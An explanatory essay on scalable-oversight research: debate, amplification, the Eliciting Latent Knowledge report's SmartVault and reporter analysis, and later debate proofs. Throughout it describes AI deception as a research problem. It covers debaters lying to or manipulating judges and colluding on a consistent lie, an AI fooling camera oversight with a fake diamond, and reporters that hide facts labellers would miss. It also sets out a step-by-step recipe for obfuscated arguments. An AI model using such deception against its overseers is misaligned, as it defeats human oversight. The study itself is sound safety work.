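Irving told the Future of Life Institute that human flaws were the most important reason to be concerned. One flaw is belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob gets only one line of argument to correct it, and that argument may rest on premises the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. The psychology studies they cite on changing the conditions of judgment are inconclusive.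 Two found that time pressure affects belief bias, for example, and one didn't.

A judge can also be unbiased but unable to follow the argument. Suppose the agents are debating a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to a single inference, such as "every glorp is a frim, and this is a glorp, so this is a frim". The judge can approve it without knowing what a glorp is. Alice can't then move on to another complaint, because she has already committed to where the *first* mistake is.

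Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether an agent could slip in a step that only looks logical, a question they leave to experiments. They would accept a debate that ends in an honest admission of ignorance, but write that successful lies could be disastrous. The procedure also requires Alice to know where the first mistake is, an assumption that later work on obfuscated arguments called into question. Years later, Irving wrote in a forum comment that follow-up experiments were too underpowered to detect that problem.

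Even a judge who understands every step might reward the wrong side. A doctor may reach a diagnosis from ten mild symptoms, none of which proves much alone, but a debate follows one line of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest having one agent summarize all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the pieces of evidence combine in a way as simple as addition, but may not work otherwise. Sound ways of reasoning that people haven't discovered yet are a harder problem, because the honest agent may be unable to convince the judge that they are sound. Christiano had already raised this doubt in *Human arguments and AI control*, where he asked whether a system can justify to someone else everything it can conclude.

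On manipulation, Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to make a judge do something dangerous. An agent would need several, and its opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. They admit this leaves an "uneasy dichotomy". If the system is safe only because neither agent has ever tried manipulation, it may not withstand the first serious attempt. They also considered rewarding both agents when both seem honest, since training an AI to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. A shared reward would make things worse, because two agents who can both win can agree on a consistent lie.

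Christiano was less convinced than this passage suggests. When a commenter in the forum thread asked how anyone could know that Bob would spot an attack on the judge and stop it in time, Christiano answered that he wasn't "sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack". The commenter then asked whether the paper's wording reflected the lead author's position. Christiano called the wording a compromise not far from his own view, and added that short sentences help but don't fix the problem. This small difference between the authors appears only in the forum thread.

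The worry about random processes includes a rather embarrassing special case. To settle the average height of everyone in the world, agents who follow the paper's procedure have to divide the population again and again until they reach one person. By 2019 Irving had a shortcut. An agent states an average, someone picks a person at random, and the agent loses points equal to the square of its error. If the agent states *c* and the true average is *μ*, the expected loss is

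variance of heights + (*c* − *μ*)²

The agent can't affect the variance, so it does best by stating the true average. Irving still had no settled answer for vaguer statistical judgments, such as a feeling based on years of weather data that it will rain tomorrow.

### Why the amplification paper has no such list

Christiano and Amodei worked on both "AI safety via debate" and "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts", but the second paper has no comparable list of doubts, only the four simplifications in its experiments. Both papers are preprints, so the format can't have required leaving the doubts out.

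None of the four people involved seems to have explained the difference, so the papers' stated aims are probably the best guide. Irving and colleagues set out to describe debate as an approach to alignment, and they say in their abstract that they focus on its potential weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues wanted to show that a model can learn without an outside score. Machine-learning researchers could assess that result without having a view on whether a future agent would be benign.

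Lack of space explains less of why the paper has no page on safety. If its three authors submitted it to a conference, a page limit may have shortened the main text. But the appendices include the dimensions of the network's layers, so they also had room for a page on safety.

The choice of lead author may have mattered too. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked Irving why he was optimistic and pessimistic, he kept the optimism short because he found more of it "less interesting than worrying about stuff". He also had no LessWrong account in May 2018, so somebody else posted his replies in the forum thread. Christiano already had a blog where he could publish his doubts, while the paper was the obvious place for Irving's. This is only a guess, and Christiano also co-wrote the paper with the long list.

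### What early readers added

A long comment in the forum thread praised the number of worries in the paper and then raised several more. One concerned the paper's remedy for weak evidence, which has agents state their confidence in each point so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the agent overstated it. Suppose Alice defends a bridge budget with ten estimates. Even if she is honest and well calibrated, she will be a little overconfident about roughly five of them. Bob can ignore the other five, spend twice as long on each overconfident estimate, and attack the worst. The remedy could therefore penalize an honest agent. Christiano was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

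The same commenter thought that short debates would favour answers with short defences. A program's speed can be given in one number, but a case for its design may take pages, so the agents would learn to write fast programs with poor designs. Irving agreed that the bias exists, but said one could also call it a bias toward answers people can be confident of.

Another commenter pointed out that Alice could run a long calculation before the debate and lie about the result, because Bob would have no time to repeat the calculation. The paper doesn't discuss this case, but it does suggest letting each agent see the other's internal activations. Irving and colleagues thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover "if not to refute". Bob might then know that Alice was lying and still be unable to prove it to the judge.

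Other reactions raised points already in the paper. Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, reports that the forum user Vaniver played several games on OpenAI's debate website and became more optimistic about debate, but worried that it works there only because the examples are toy problems. Irving and colleagues had written that someone could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions.

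Under the paper's rules the judge never speaks, a practical flaw that neither the early comments nor the list of worries mentioned. Irving encountered it when he argued the honest side of an informal debate about quantum computing. The judge misunderstood his framing of the question at the start and nobody noticed, so his case looked harder than it was for the rest of the debate. He later told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that a silent judge was obviously wrong. He expected that an agent trained to win would learn to ask the judge for an opinion partway through, to find out whether its argument was working. He answered the concern that this would also help an agent manipulate the judge by saying he wouldn't feel safe with a malicious debater just because it had a poor model of the person judging it.

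The 2014 post already had a version of this, in which Alice and Bob could use some of their share of Judy's attention to ask what she thought about a key issue before they took the whole dispute to her.

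## Eliciting latent knowledge: the earlier posts compared with the 2021 report

The ELK report of December 2021 refers readers to the posts behind it, unlike the two papers of 2018. In one footnote, Christiano and colleagues list the debate and amplification papers next to posts on ALBA, reliability amplification and security amplification. They also kept most of what Christiano had written about the problem since 2020. They left out much less than the amplification paper had, and usually explained why when they set something aside.

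### Why Christiano looked beyond amplification

In 2020 Christiano began to write about "inaccessible" information. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Anyone can check the prediction by waiting for her to speak. To predict well, the model probably needs some representation of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?", so there is no obvious way to train it to answer correctly. It might answer correctly anyway, just as a model trained to predict tomorrow might also do well on next month, but Christiano didn't want to rely on this.

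He worried that these unavailable facts would often be the important ones. He compared the situation to a company that makes every decision by testing two options and keeping whichever scores better on something easy to measure. Its code would become unmaintainable and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because no test measured either. People who could ask their AI systems only about checkable facts would be at a similar disadvantage against a system that acted on everything it knew.

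Amplification and debate would help, but Christiano thought neither was likely to be a complete solution on its own. For example, an experienced programmer may sense, without being able to say why, that some code will be hard to maintain. This intuition comes from years of trial and error, so splitting the question into parts doesn't recover it. If a model has knowledge like this and the team of assisted people never works it out, distillation can't pass it on to the next model.

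Christiano told a commenter that the post was mainly a record of his thinking, and that his views would probably change too much for a careful explanation to be worth the time.

In November 2021, a reader of the amplification sequence asked whether anyone was still pursuing the idea. Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but that it was limited by inaccessible information and by the size of the tree of subquestions, which now seemed to depend on how capable the models were. These limits had led him to a related method, imitative generalization, and he and his colleagues were now studying the hardest cases for that method. He saw all of these as training strategies within one continuing approach. He promised to write about the hard cases soon, and the ELK report came out six weeks later.

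### Imitative generalization

Beth Barnes, who worked on the method with Christiano at OpenAI, explained it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. In her example, a model learns dog breeds from labelled photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. The model may learn that white pixels in the bottom half mean "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. A person would find it more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

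Barnes's method uses this human judgment. A computer searches for a set of instructions, z, with the highest score on

log prior(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions, and the second measures how well people who follow them would label the known photographs. People then label the new photographs using the best instructions, and a model learns from those labels. People make the step from snow to grass, so the model doesn't have to make it unsupervised.

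It is hard to say what z should be. Written instructions containing everything a vision model knows would be extremely long. Barnes also considers a neural network with notes on what its parts do, but somebody has to check the notes. If a note mislabels the snow detector as a husky detector, the network still fits the training photographs just as well. She describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

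By June 2021 Christiano expected that z would sometimes need its own neural network to translate what a model is thinking into human language. He would then have to ensure that this network translated honestly, which was close to his original problem.

### The posts of May and June 2021

Christiano took up that problem in three posts over sixteen days. The second, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, describes the simplest strategy, which is to train a system both to do some task and to answer questions, using only questions that people can answer reliably. If the system then buys a stock because it expects a merger, its owner can ask why and learn about the merger. Christiano wrote that many of the optimists he had met in machine learning expected capable models to generalize this way. He worried that a model might instead learn to give whatever answer training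 rewards.

The first of the three posts, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, explains why training might produce the second kind of model. Suppose a model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice. An honest answerer has to translate this from the model's internal terms into English, which takes a lot of rules. The second kind only has to predict what a human labeller would write, and it can use what the model has already learned about humans. Training tends to find simpler solutions, so it may produce the second kind, which will conceal the blackmail whenever the labeller would miss it.

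Christiano made up some numbers to illustrate this. The model's knowledge of the world takes N bits to specify, where N is a trillion. An honest answerer takes another 10,000 bits, and one that predicts human answers takes only 1,000. His proposal was to learn both answerers and half of the world knowledge first, leaving out how people behave. Training would then fill in the rest on the condition that both answerers agree on the training questions. Only about one in 2^10,000 possible accounts of human behaviour would meet this condition, so the condition itself supplies 10,000 bits:

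(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

The honest answerer is now level with its rival but has no advantage over it. To give it one, Christiano wanted to add cases in which careful labelling corrects the mistakes of ordinary labelling. He thought almost none of the specifics were likely to hold up over the long term. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a July follow-up written after work with him, identified numerous problems with the proposal and could patch only some of them.

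In the third post, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano describes a case that the May proposal didn't seem to handle. Predicting human answers may be the simpler policy even if the model had no other reason to learn about people. He defines the two policies in symbols:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

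Here q is a question and ω is an observation, such as a video. A possible history of the world is s in human terms and s′ in the AI's terms. O and O′ give what the camera would show in each history. The first policy finds histories in human terms that would explain the video and answers from those. The second finds histories in the AI's terms that would explain it, then converts them into human terms with the map c. Only the second policy can report that someone has hacked the camera, but it needs c, which could be very complicated.

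A note on this post now describes it as superseded by the ELK report. The report keeps the two policies but replaces most of the symbols with pictures of a diamond.

### The SmartVault

The diamond sits in a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. People can watch through a camera but can't work the machinery themselves, so an AI system does it. A part of the system called the predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then chooses the sequence whose predicted video people would like best. This is a good way to protect the diamond until the system finds a sequence that swaps it for a convincing fake. The predicted video for that sequence looks just as good as one showing the real diamond.

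Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions about them. To analyse what the reporter might learn, they assume that the predictor and the people watching both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows show which facts depend on which others, and probabilities describe how. For example, if rain makes the pavement wet, a wet pavement makes it more likely that it rained.

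The two nets contain different facts. The predictor's net might record what is at every point in space, while the human's net has a single entry for where the diamond is, such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and fills in the entry in the human's net. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

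Here are five invented cases, all with the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Case | What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training 2 | A robber walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training 3 | A trapdoor catches the robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
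| Training 4 | A robber covers the lens with a crooked photograph and takes the diamond | A photograph with its edge showing | No | No | No |
| New case | A robber feeds a perfect recording to the camera and takes the diamond | The diamond | None | No | Yes |

Both reporters get all four training cases right, so the labels don't determine which one training finds. Having people label the new case too would make things worse, because they would see a diamond and write "yes". The human simulator would then match all five labels and the direct translator only four.

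The same is true of any mistake that labellers make consistently, because the human simulator copies it. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside. They think there are plausible ways to keep the error rate low enough, and that eliciting latent knowledge is hard even with perfect labels.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. Each round goes as follows:

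1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor and the people reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should find in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story doesn't hold together.

If the story holds up, the builder has to propose a new method. Under this worst-case standard, one plausible failure is enough to reject a method, even if that failure is unlikely. A method that fails on Bayes nets therefore isn't good enough, because a real AI system could reason that way about some things, even though nobody expects one to reason with a tidy Bayes net.

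Christiano and colleagues chose such a strict standard because a method that depends on people outsmarting an AI system may stop working soon after the system overtakes them, and by then there may be little time to find another. They also note that they can try many ideas on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

The breaker must show a clear failure: the model understands the question and knows the right answer, but gives one that is plainly wrong. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake in its place qualifies, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years doesn't, since people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond was still there.

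Christiano had already described essentially the same method in an earlier post, which the report cites. The report works through many rounds of proposal and counterexample, so an outsider can learn the method. According to a footnote, the method plays a role similar to proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. It provides weaker evidence than either, because a proposal survives only until somebody thinks of a counterexample, and people have to judge whether the counterexample works.

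### Why amplification and debate don't solve it

The first few rounds are attempts to find better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. This defeats a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that copies an ideal observer who checks for every trick a human could have thought of.

The next proposal gives the person AI assistants trained by amplification, debate or a similar method. Christiano and colleagues assume these methods work as well as anyone could hope and the assistants honestly explain everything they can. With enough help, the person could understand the vault much better and label many more cases correctly.

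But the assistants may need too much computation. Ordinary training improves a model's predictions through many small adjustments that nobody has to understand. Explaining the same knowledge to people could take far more computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more computation to train.

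"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls for a solution that takes only slightly more resources than training the unsafe system, as Christiano did in 2017. With so few extra resources, the assistants may not teach people everything the predictor knows. The vault could then exploit a quirk of its transistors that nobody has explained to them, and the human simulator would fail to report it.

The 2021 report turns Christiano's 2020 doubt into a specific counterexample. The counterexample leaves open whether amplification and debate can train useful assistants, but even if they can, someone still has to find out what the predictor knows.

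Imitative generalization seems to avoid the efficiency problem by searching directly for the best Bayes net that people could adopt. In the worst case, though, the best net contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict videos very well without knowing which part of the net was about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the two nets ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that make up the world in a model. They give MIRI's researchers considerable credit for starting work on it long before them. They considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification" but chose a new name, partly because it would mean more to people in machine learning.

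### A proposal that looks at timing

If better labels aren't enough, training could penalize the human simulator for how it works, most obviously for its complexity or computing time. Both penalties fail in a similar way, because a direct translator may need to do more as the predictor's net grows, while the work of simulating a person depends mostly on the person. If the predictor is large enough, the human simulator could get the smaller penalty.

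Christiano and colleagues then try a cleverer penalty, based on how much computation the predictor had to do to produce the values the reporter reads. The predictor computes the video last. The human simulator needs the video, but the direct translator needs only the diamond's location, which the predictor should have computed earlier, so the direct translator should receive a smaller penalty. The penalty would also count the reporter's own computation, so that the reporter couldn't avoid it by reading only the earliest values and redoing the rest itself.

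Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator must first determine whether people will ever see the rip. This takes more computation, so here the penalty works as the builder intended.

The breaker replies with a reporter that stops reading as soon as it can determine which answer people will accept, because reading further takes more computation. People accept "yes" if the diamond is there or if they merely believe it is, so the reporter looks for evidence of either.

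A more careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. When the robber tampers with the camera, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it has already computed that nobody will ever see one. The hurried reporter can therefore answer "yes" right away, before an honest reporter could. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, the penalty may favour a reporter that tracks human belief, which is the kind it was meant to rule out.

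Christiano and colleagues still count this as progress. The hurried reporter also has to look for evidence about the real diamond, so it probably contains something like a direct translator. They hoped to strengthen the penalties until bad reporters generally contained one, and then to use imitative generalization to extract the honest part. They thought the first step had less than a 50% chance of working.

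### What the appendices add

The appendix with the problem statement is the closest the report comes to a specification. Given any model and the method used to train it, a solution has to supply a version of the model that also answers questions, takes a similar amount of computation to train, runs about as fast and does its original job about as well. This version must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

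Christiano and colleagues could not define "knows", but they list signs of it. For example, something in the model's computation closely tracks the real diamond, and this tracking helps the model predict well. They don't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem. The missing definition is a large gap in a problem statement, but it matters less as long as every counterexample is as clear as the case of the stolen diamond.

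Another appendix limits the questions to ones that people already understand. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain control what he says. If Alice asks him for a random number and the machines make him say "7", the AI can attribute this to chance. But if she asks for the capital of France and the machines make him say "Paris", the AI may not claim that he learned it at school, because people have a definite idea of how Bob came to know the answer, and that idea is now wrong.

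This restriction came from the June 2021 post on world-model mismatches, where Christiano argued that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. In the report, he and his colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow questions are enough for safety. If AI systems kept people safe and let them think, people could settle the harder questions later.

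An example based on the Game of Life makes the comparison between the two reporters more exact. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In this example it is the whole world, and people see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They know about a few kinds of objects, including one that moves diagonally, but not which cells make them up. A direct translator has to store the pattern of cells for each object, so its size grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, so its size is assumed to grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

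This example also started as a post, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano. Its author published it with a warning that it was incomplete and probably didn't make sense. The report's version includes short programs for both reporters, but it still assumes the growth rates without proving them.

### What changed between the posts and the report

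| Element | Posts, 2020–2021 | Report, December 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival ways of answering | Honest answers, or whatever answers training rewards | Direct translator and human simulator | Kept, with new names |
| Training on questions people can answer | The "naive" strategy | The first proposal to fail | Kept |
| Looking for worst cases | Described in a separate post | Played out over many rounds | Kept and expanded |
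| Imitative generalization | A possible solution | Fails alone, but part of the larger plan | Kept in part |
| Reusing the predictor's knowledge of people | A main worry in May 2021 | Discussed in an appendix | Set aside |
| The estimate in bits | Worked through | Absent, though an appendix generalizes the method | Dropped |
| Symbols for the two policies | Central to one post | Replaced by diagrams and short programs | Changed |
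| The SmartVault | Absent | The main example | Added |
| Signs that a model "knows" something | Absent | Listed in an appendix | Added |

The most important thing Christiano and colleagues set aside is the worry about reuse. In May 2021 Christiano had assumed that a dishonest answerer would reuse what the model already knew about people. In the report, he and his colleagues assume that it could learn to simulate people on its own. Preventing reuse wouldn't prevent this, so a solution has to deal with it anyway. They say so in an appendix and call the change a small step forward.

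The 2021 report is the "formal version" of the earlier posts only in the sense that it states the problem more precisely and attacks proposals with a method other people can repeat. It has no theorems or experiments, and its main text has less mathematical notation than the June post on world-model mismatches. ARC's announcement was similarly modest, describing the main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems hard and important.

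In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano called for tests of whether models trained to be honest on questions people can check stay honest on questions people can't check. He thought people could learn a lot from running these tests right away. Other researchers later tested language models for latent knowledge.

### The forecast for 2022

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. They differed on the odds; Christiano would have given perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that qualitatively changed their picture. The authors were also very unsure how much of the problem they had found. Matching the two Bayes nets might be half of the remaining difficulty or only a twentieth, because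 a real predictor might also train or run other models inside itself.

It is hard to judge whether the hope was met, since either a solution or a clearer view of the difficulty would satisfy it. ARC's next public account, *ELK prize results*, followed a contest for new proposals and was still about telling a direct translator from a human simulator. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in another but the videos are identical, a human simulator has to give the same answer both times, while a direct translator can give different ones. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers for no good reason. The suggestion continues the builder's game and falls well short of the major progress to which Christiano had given a 25% chance.

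The authors had been most excited about a different idea, which they admitted was vague. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own knowledge is consistent, whereas a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. If someone could precisely define a "reason" for consistency, training could favor the right one. ARC later studied this question mathematically.

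## What the mathematical proofs established

Debate has more mathematics behind it than amplification or ELK. The 2018 debate paper has one short theorem, about debaters with unlimited computing power. Since 2023, researchers have proved related results for debaters with limited computing power, but only for arguments that meet extra conditions. The 2018 result extends to amplification by analogy. Nobody seems to have proved that any method for ELK works, although ARC has worked for years on the mathematics it expects a solution to need.

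### The 2018 theorem

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. If n is the size of the problem, polynomial growth, such as n², counts as manageable, while exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, doesn't. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ has 31 digits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge needing only polynomial time that two debaters who play perfectly will lead to the right answer in a polynomial number of statements.

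In the proof, a quick program H takes the judge's place and answers yes or no. The program can settle harder questions as the debaters get more turns:

1. H(q): the program answers question q by itself.
2. ∃x H(q, x): Alice supplies a statement x, and H checks it. "∃x" means "there is an x such that". A solved sudoku works like this, since checking it is much easier than solving it.
3. ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): Bob replies with y. "∀y" means "for every y", so Alice wins only if H still says yes after Bob's best reply.
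4. ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …): the turns continue.

When chess players say that White can force mate, they mean that there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on until mate. Every PSPACE problem can be put in this form with a polynomial number of turns, by a textbook theorem. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices, so Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

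The paper's proof is two sentences long. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer had published the underlying idea in different terms in 1981, so the new part was applying it to training AI.

In the prime-counting debate, suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16. The correct count is 6, with 4 below 8 and 2 above. Alice's counts for the two halves must add up to 7, so at least one of them is wrong and Bob can dispute it.

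| Range | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The judge only had to add some small numbers and check whether one number was prime. Each doubling of the range adds one round, so a debate about the number of primes up to 2²⁰⁰ takes only 200 rounds. The debaters have a much harder job, because Bob has to know which half is wrong. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps to count the primes up to 2²⁰⁰.

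### The match with amplification

Amplification would count the same primes with a tree of assistants. A person asks one copy of the model about 1–8 and another about 9–16, then adds their answers. Each copy could split its own range the same way, and so on down to single numbers. The tree has 16 ends but is only four levels deep. PSPACE is also the class of problems that such a tree can solve if its depth is polynomial, however many branches it has. Irving and colleagues therefore expect the two methods to have similar capabilities in theory. In principle, amplification works through the whole tree, while a debate follows one path through it and relies on the opponent to choose the right one.

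The equivalence between debate and amplification is approximate. Debate has an advantage when good subquestions are hard to find. If a judge can compare any two vacation destinations, a debate about which of a thousand is best needs two statements. Alice names the best one, and Bob fails to name a better one. Amplification needs about ten levels of pairwise comparisons. The advantage disappears if amplification also trains a model to find the subquestions most likely to expose a mistake.

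The two methods also rest on similar assumptions about people. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Ordinary amplification, when a person has to think of the questions, assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie.

The theorem assumes a reliable judge, perfect play and unlimited computing power for the debaters. The proof also picks a program H to suit each problem and uses it as the judge, whereas a company training an AI system has to use the people it can hire. Irving and colleagues say that their complexity arguments "are analogies only", and that they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the theorem as a reason to hope that the judge's limits won't be what holds debate back.

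### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited computing power was the first of the three to cause serious trouble, in debates between people. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described tests in which people argued before human judges about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

The researchers found remedies for the first problems. Dishonest debaters gave vague answers, so the researchers introduced a fixed format in which each side lists its claims and the debate then focuses on one of them. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, which means saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement and later asking that copy what it meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so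 it can't adapt its answer. Cross-examination also extended the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose answers have exponentially long proofs.

The researchers then ran into a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal mistake that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by picking some number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't say which one without more or less factoring the number.

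The dishonest debater doesn't have to know either. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Argue that the claim is true and supports your answer.
4. Defend the new claim in the same way, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected several false claims to build on.

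This matters more because such arguments are hard to tell from honest ones. Honest arguments about the physics problems were also long, and an error in almost any step could ruin them. In two honest examples, the debaters had written out about 30 steps and were less than half done, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks a step at random will find it correct 999 times out of 1,000, compared with every time if the argument is sound. In both cases, one debater says that there is probably a mistake somewhere and the other says that there probably isn't.

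Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust only what they could verify with roughly that much computing power. This reduces the power of debate from NEXP to MA, the class of problems with short proofs that a fast, possibly randomized checker can verify. The 2018 theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power would factor the number.

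They also explained why experts are especially likely to run into this problem. A programmer who senses that some code will be hard to maintain may have good reason to be 90% sure, but no argument that a layperson could check step by step. If she has to build one, she may not know where its weak points are.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take too much computation. The new observation, from informal experiments, was that people could regularly exploit this in ordinary language. It first appeared in a forum post, but much of the later mathematics is a response to it.

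### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In this version of debate, the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and can succeed even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. A reviewed version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, while neither 2018 paper has a reviewed version on record.

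The proofs model human judgment as an oracle, which takes a question and returns an answer. The debaters can predict its answers because they have learned a lot about people, but only the judge consults real people. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks that step. A contract with 10,000 clauses would still need only one human judgment. Because Alice has to write out every step, she can't hide a mistake by leaving a step out, and Bob can go through the steps one by one.

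Another protocol handles judgments that vary from person to person. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning, and Alice leaves one study out. She has to estimate how likely a person is to say that the study has a clear flaw. If she says 75% and Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them see the flaw.

This protocol also helps with the 2018 worry about random processes, because Alice states the probability of each step but doesn't choose what happens. She and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, which decides the step. The result is random as long as at least one of their numbers really is.

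The theorem for this protocol requires the final answer to be fairly insensitive to the oracle. If small changes in human judgments can change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much, the number of judgments needed grows with K² but is constant with respect to the length of the work. That constant can be large. With the published protocol's numbers and K = 1, settling one objection would take about 20 million samples of human judgment. The researchers presumably chose those numbers to simplify the proof, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

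The larger limitation is that Alice must write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later forum post, points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning is short. The programmer with a feeling about the code has the same problem. The debaters would then have to return to expanding only part of the argument, which allows obfuscation.

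### Estimating where a mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to partial arguments but gives Bob an easier job. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she scores points if she is right.

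Suppose Alice wants to pass off a product of two large primes as a prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims of each range that it does not contain the factor. Nine claims are true and one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which one is false. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified one-round game, Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and the tenth time she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

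The same kind of argument can cause trouble for an honest Alice. Suppose all ten claims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can say that exactly one claim is false, that he doesn't know which, and that each therefore has a 90% chance of being true. This denies her conclusion outright, but each of his estimates is off by only 0.1, so she can't gain much by correcting any single one.

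The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each smaller claim changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. For the argument that needs all ten claims, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with a conclusion based on the majority of scientific studies. If two thirds of the studies find a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

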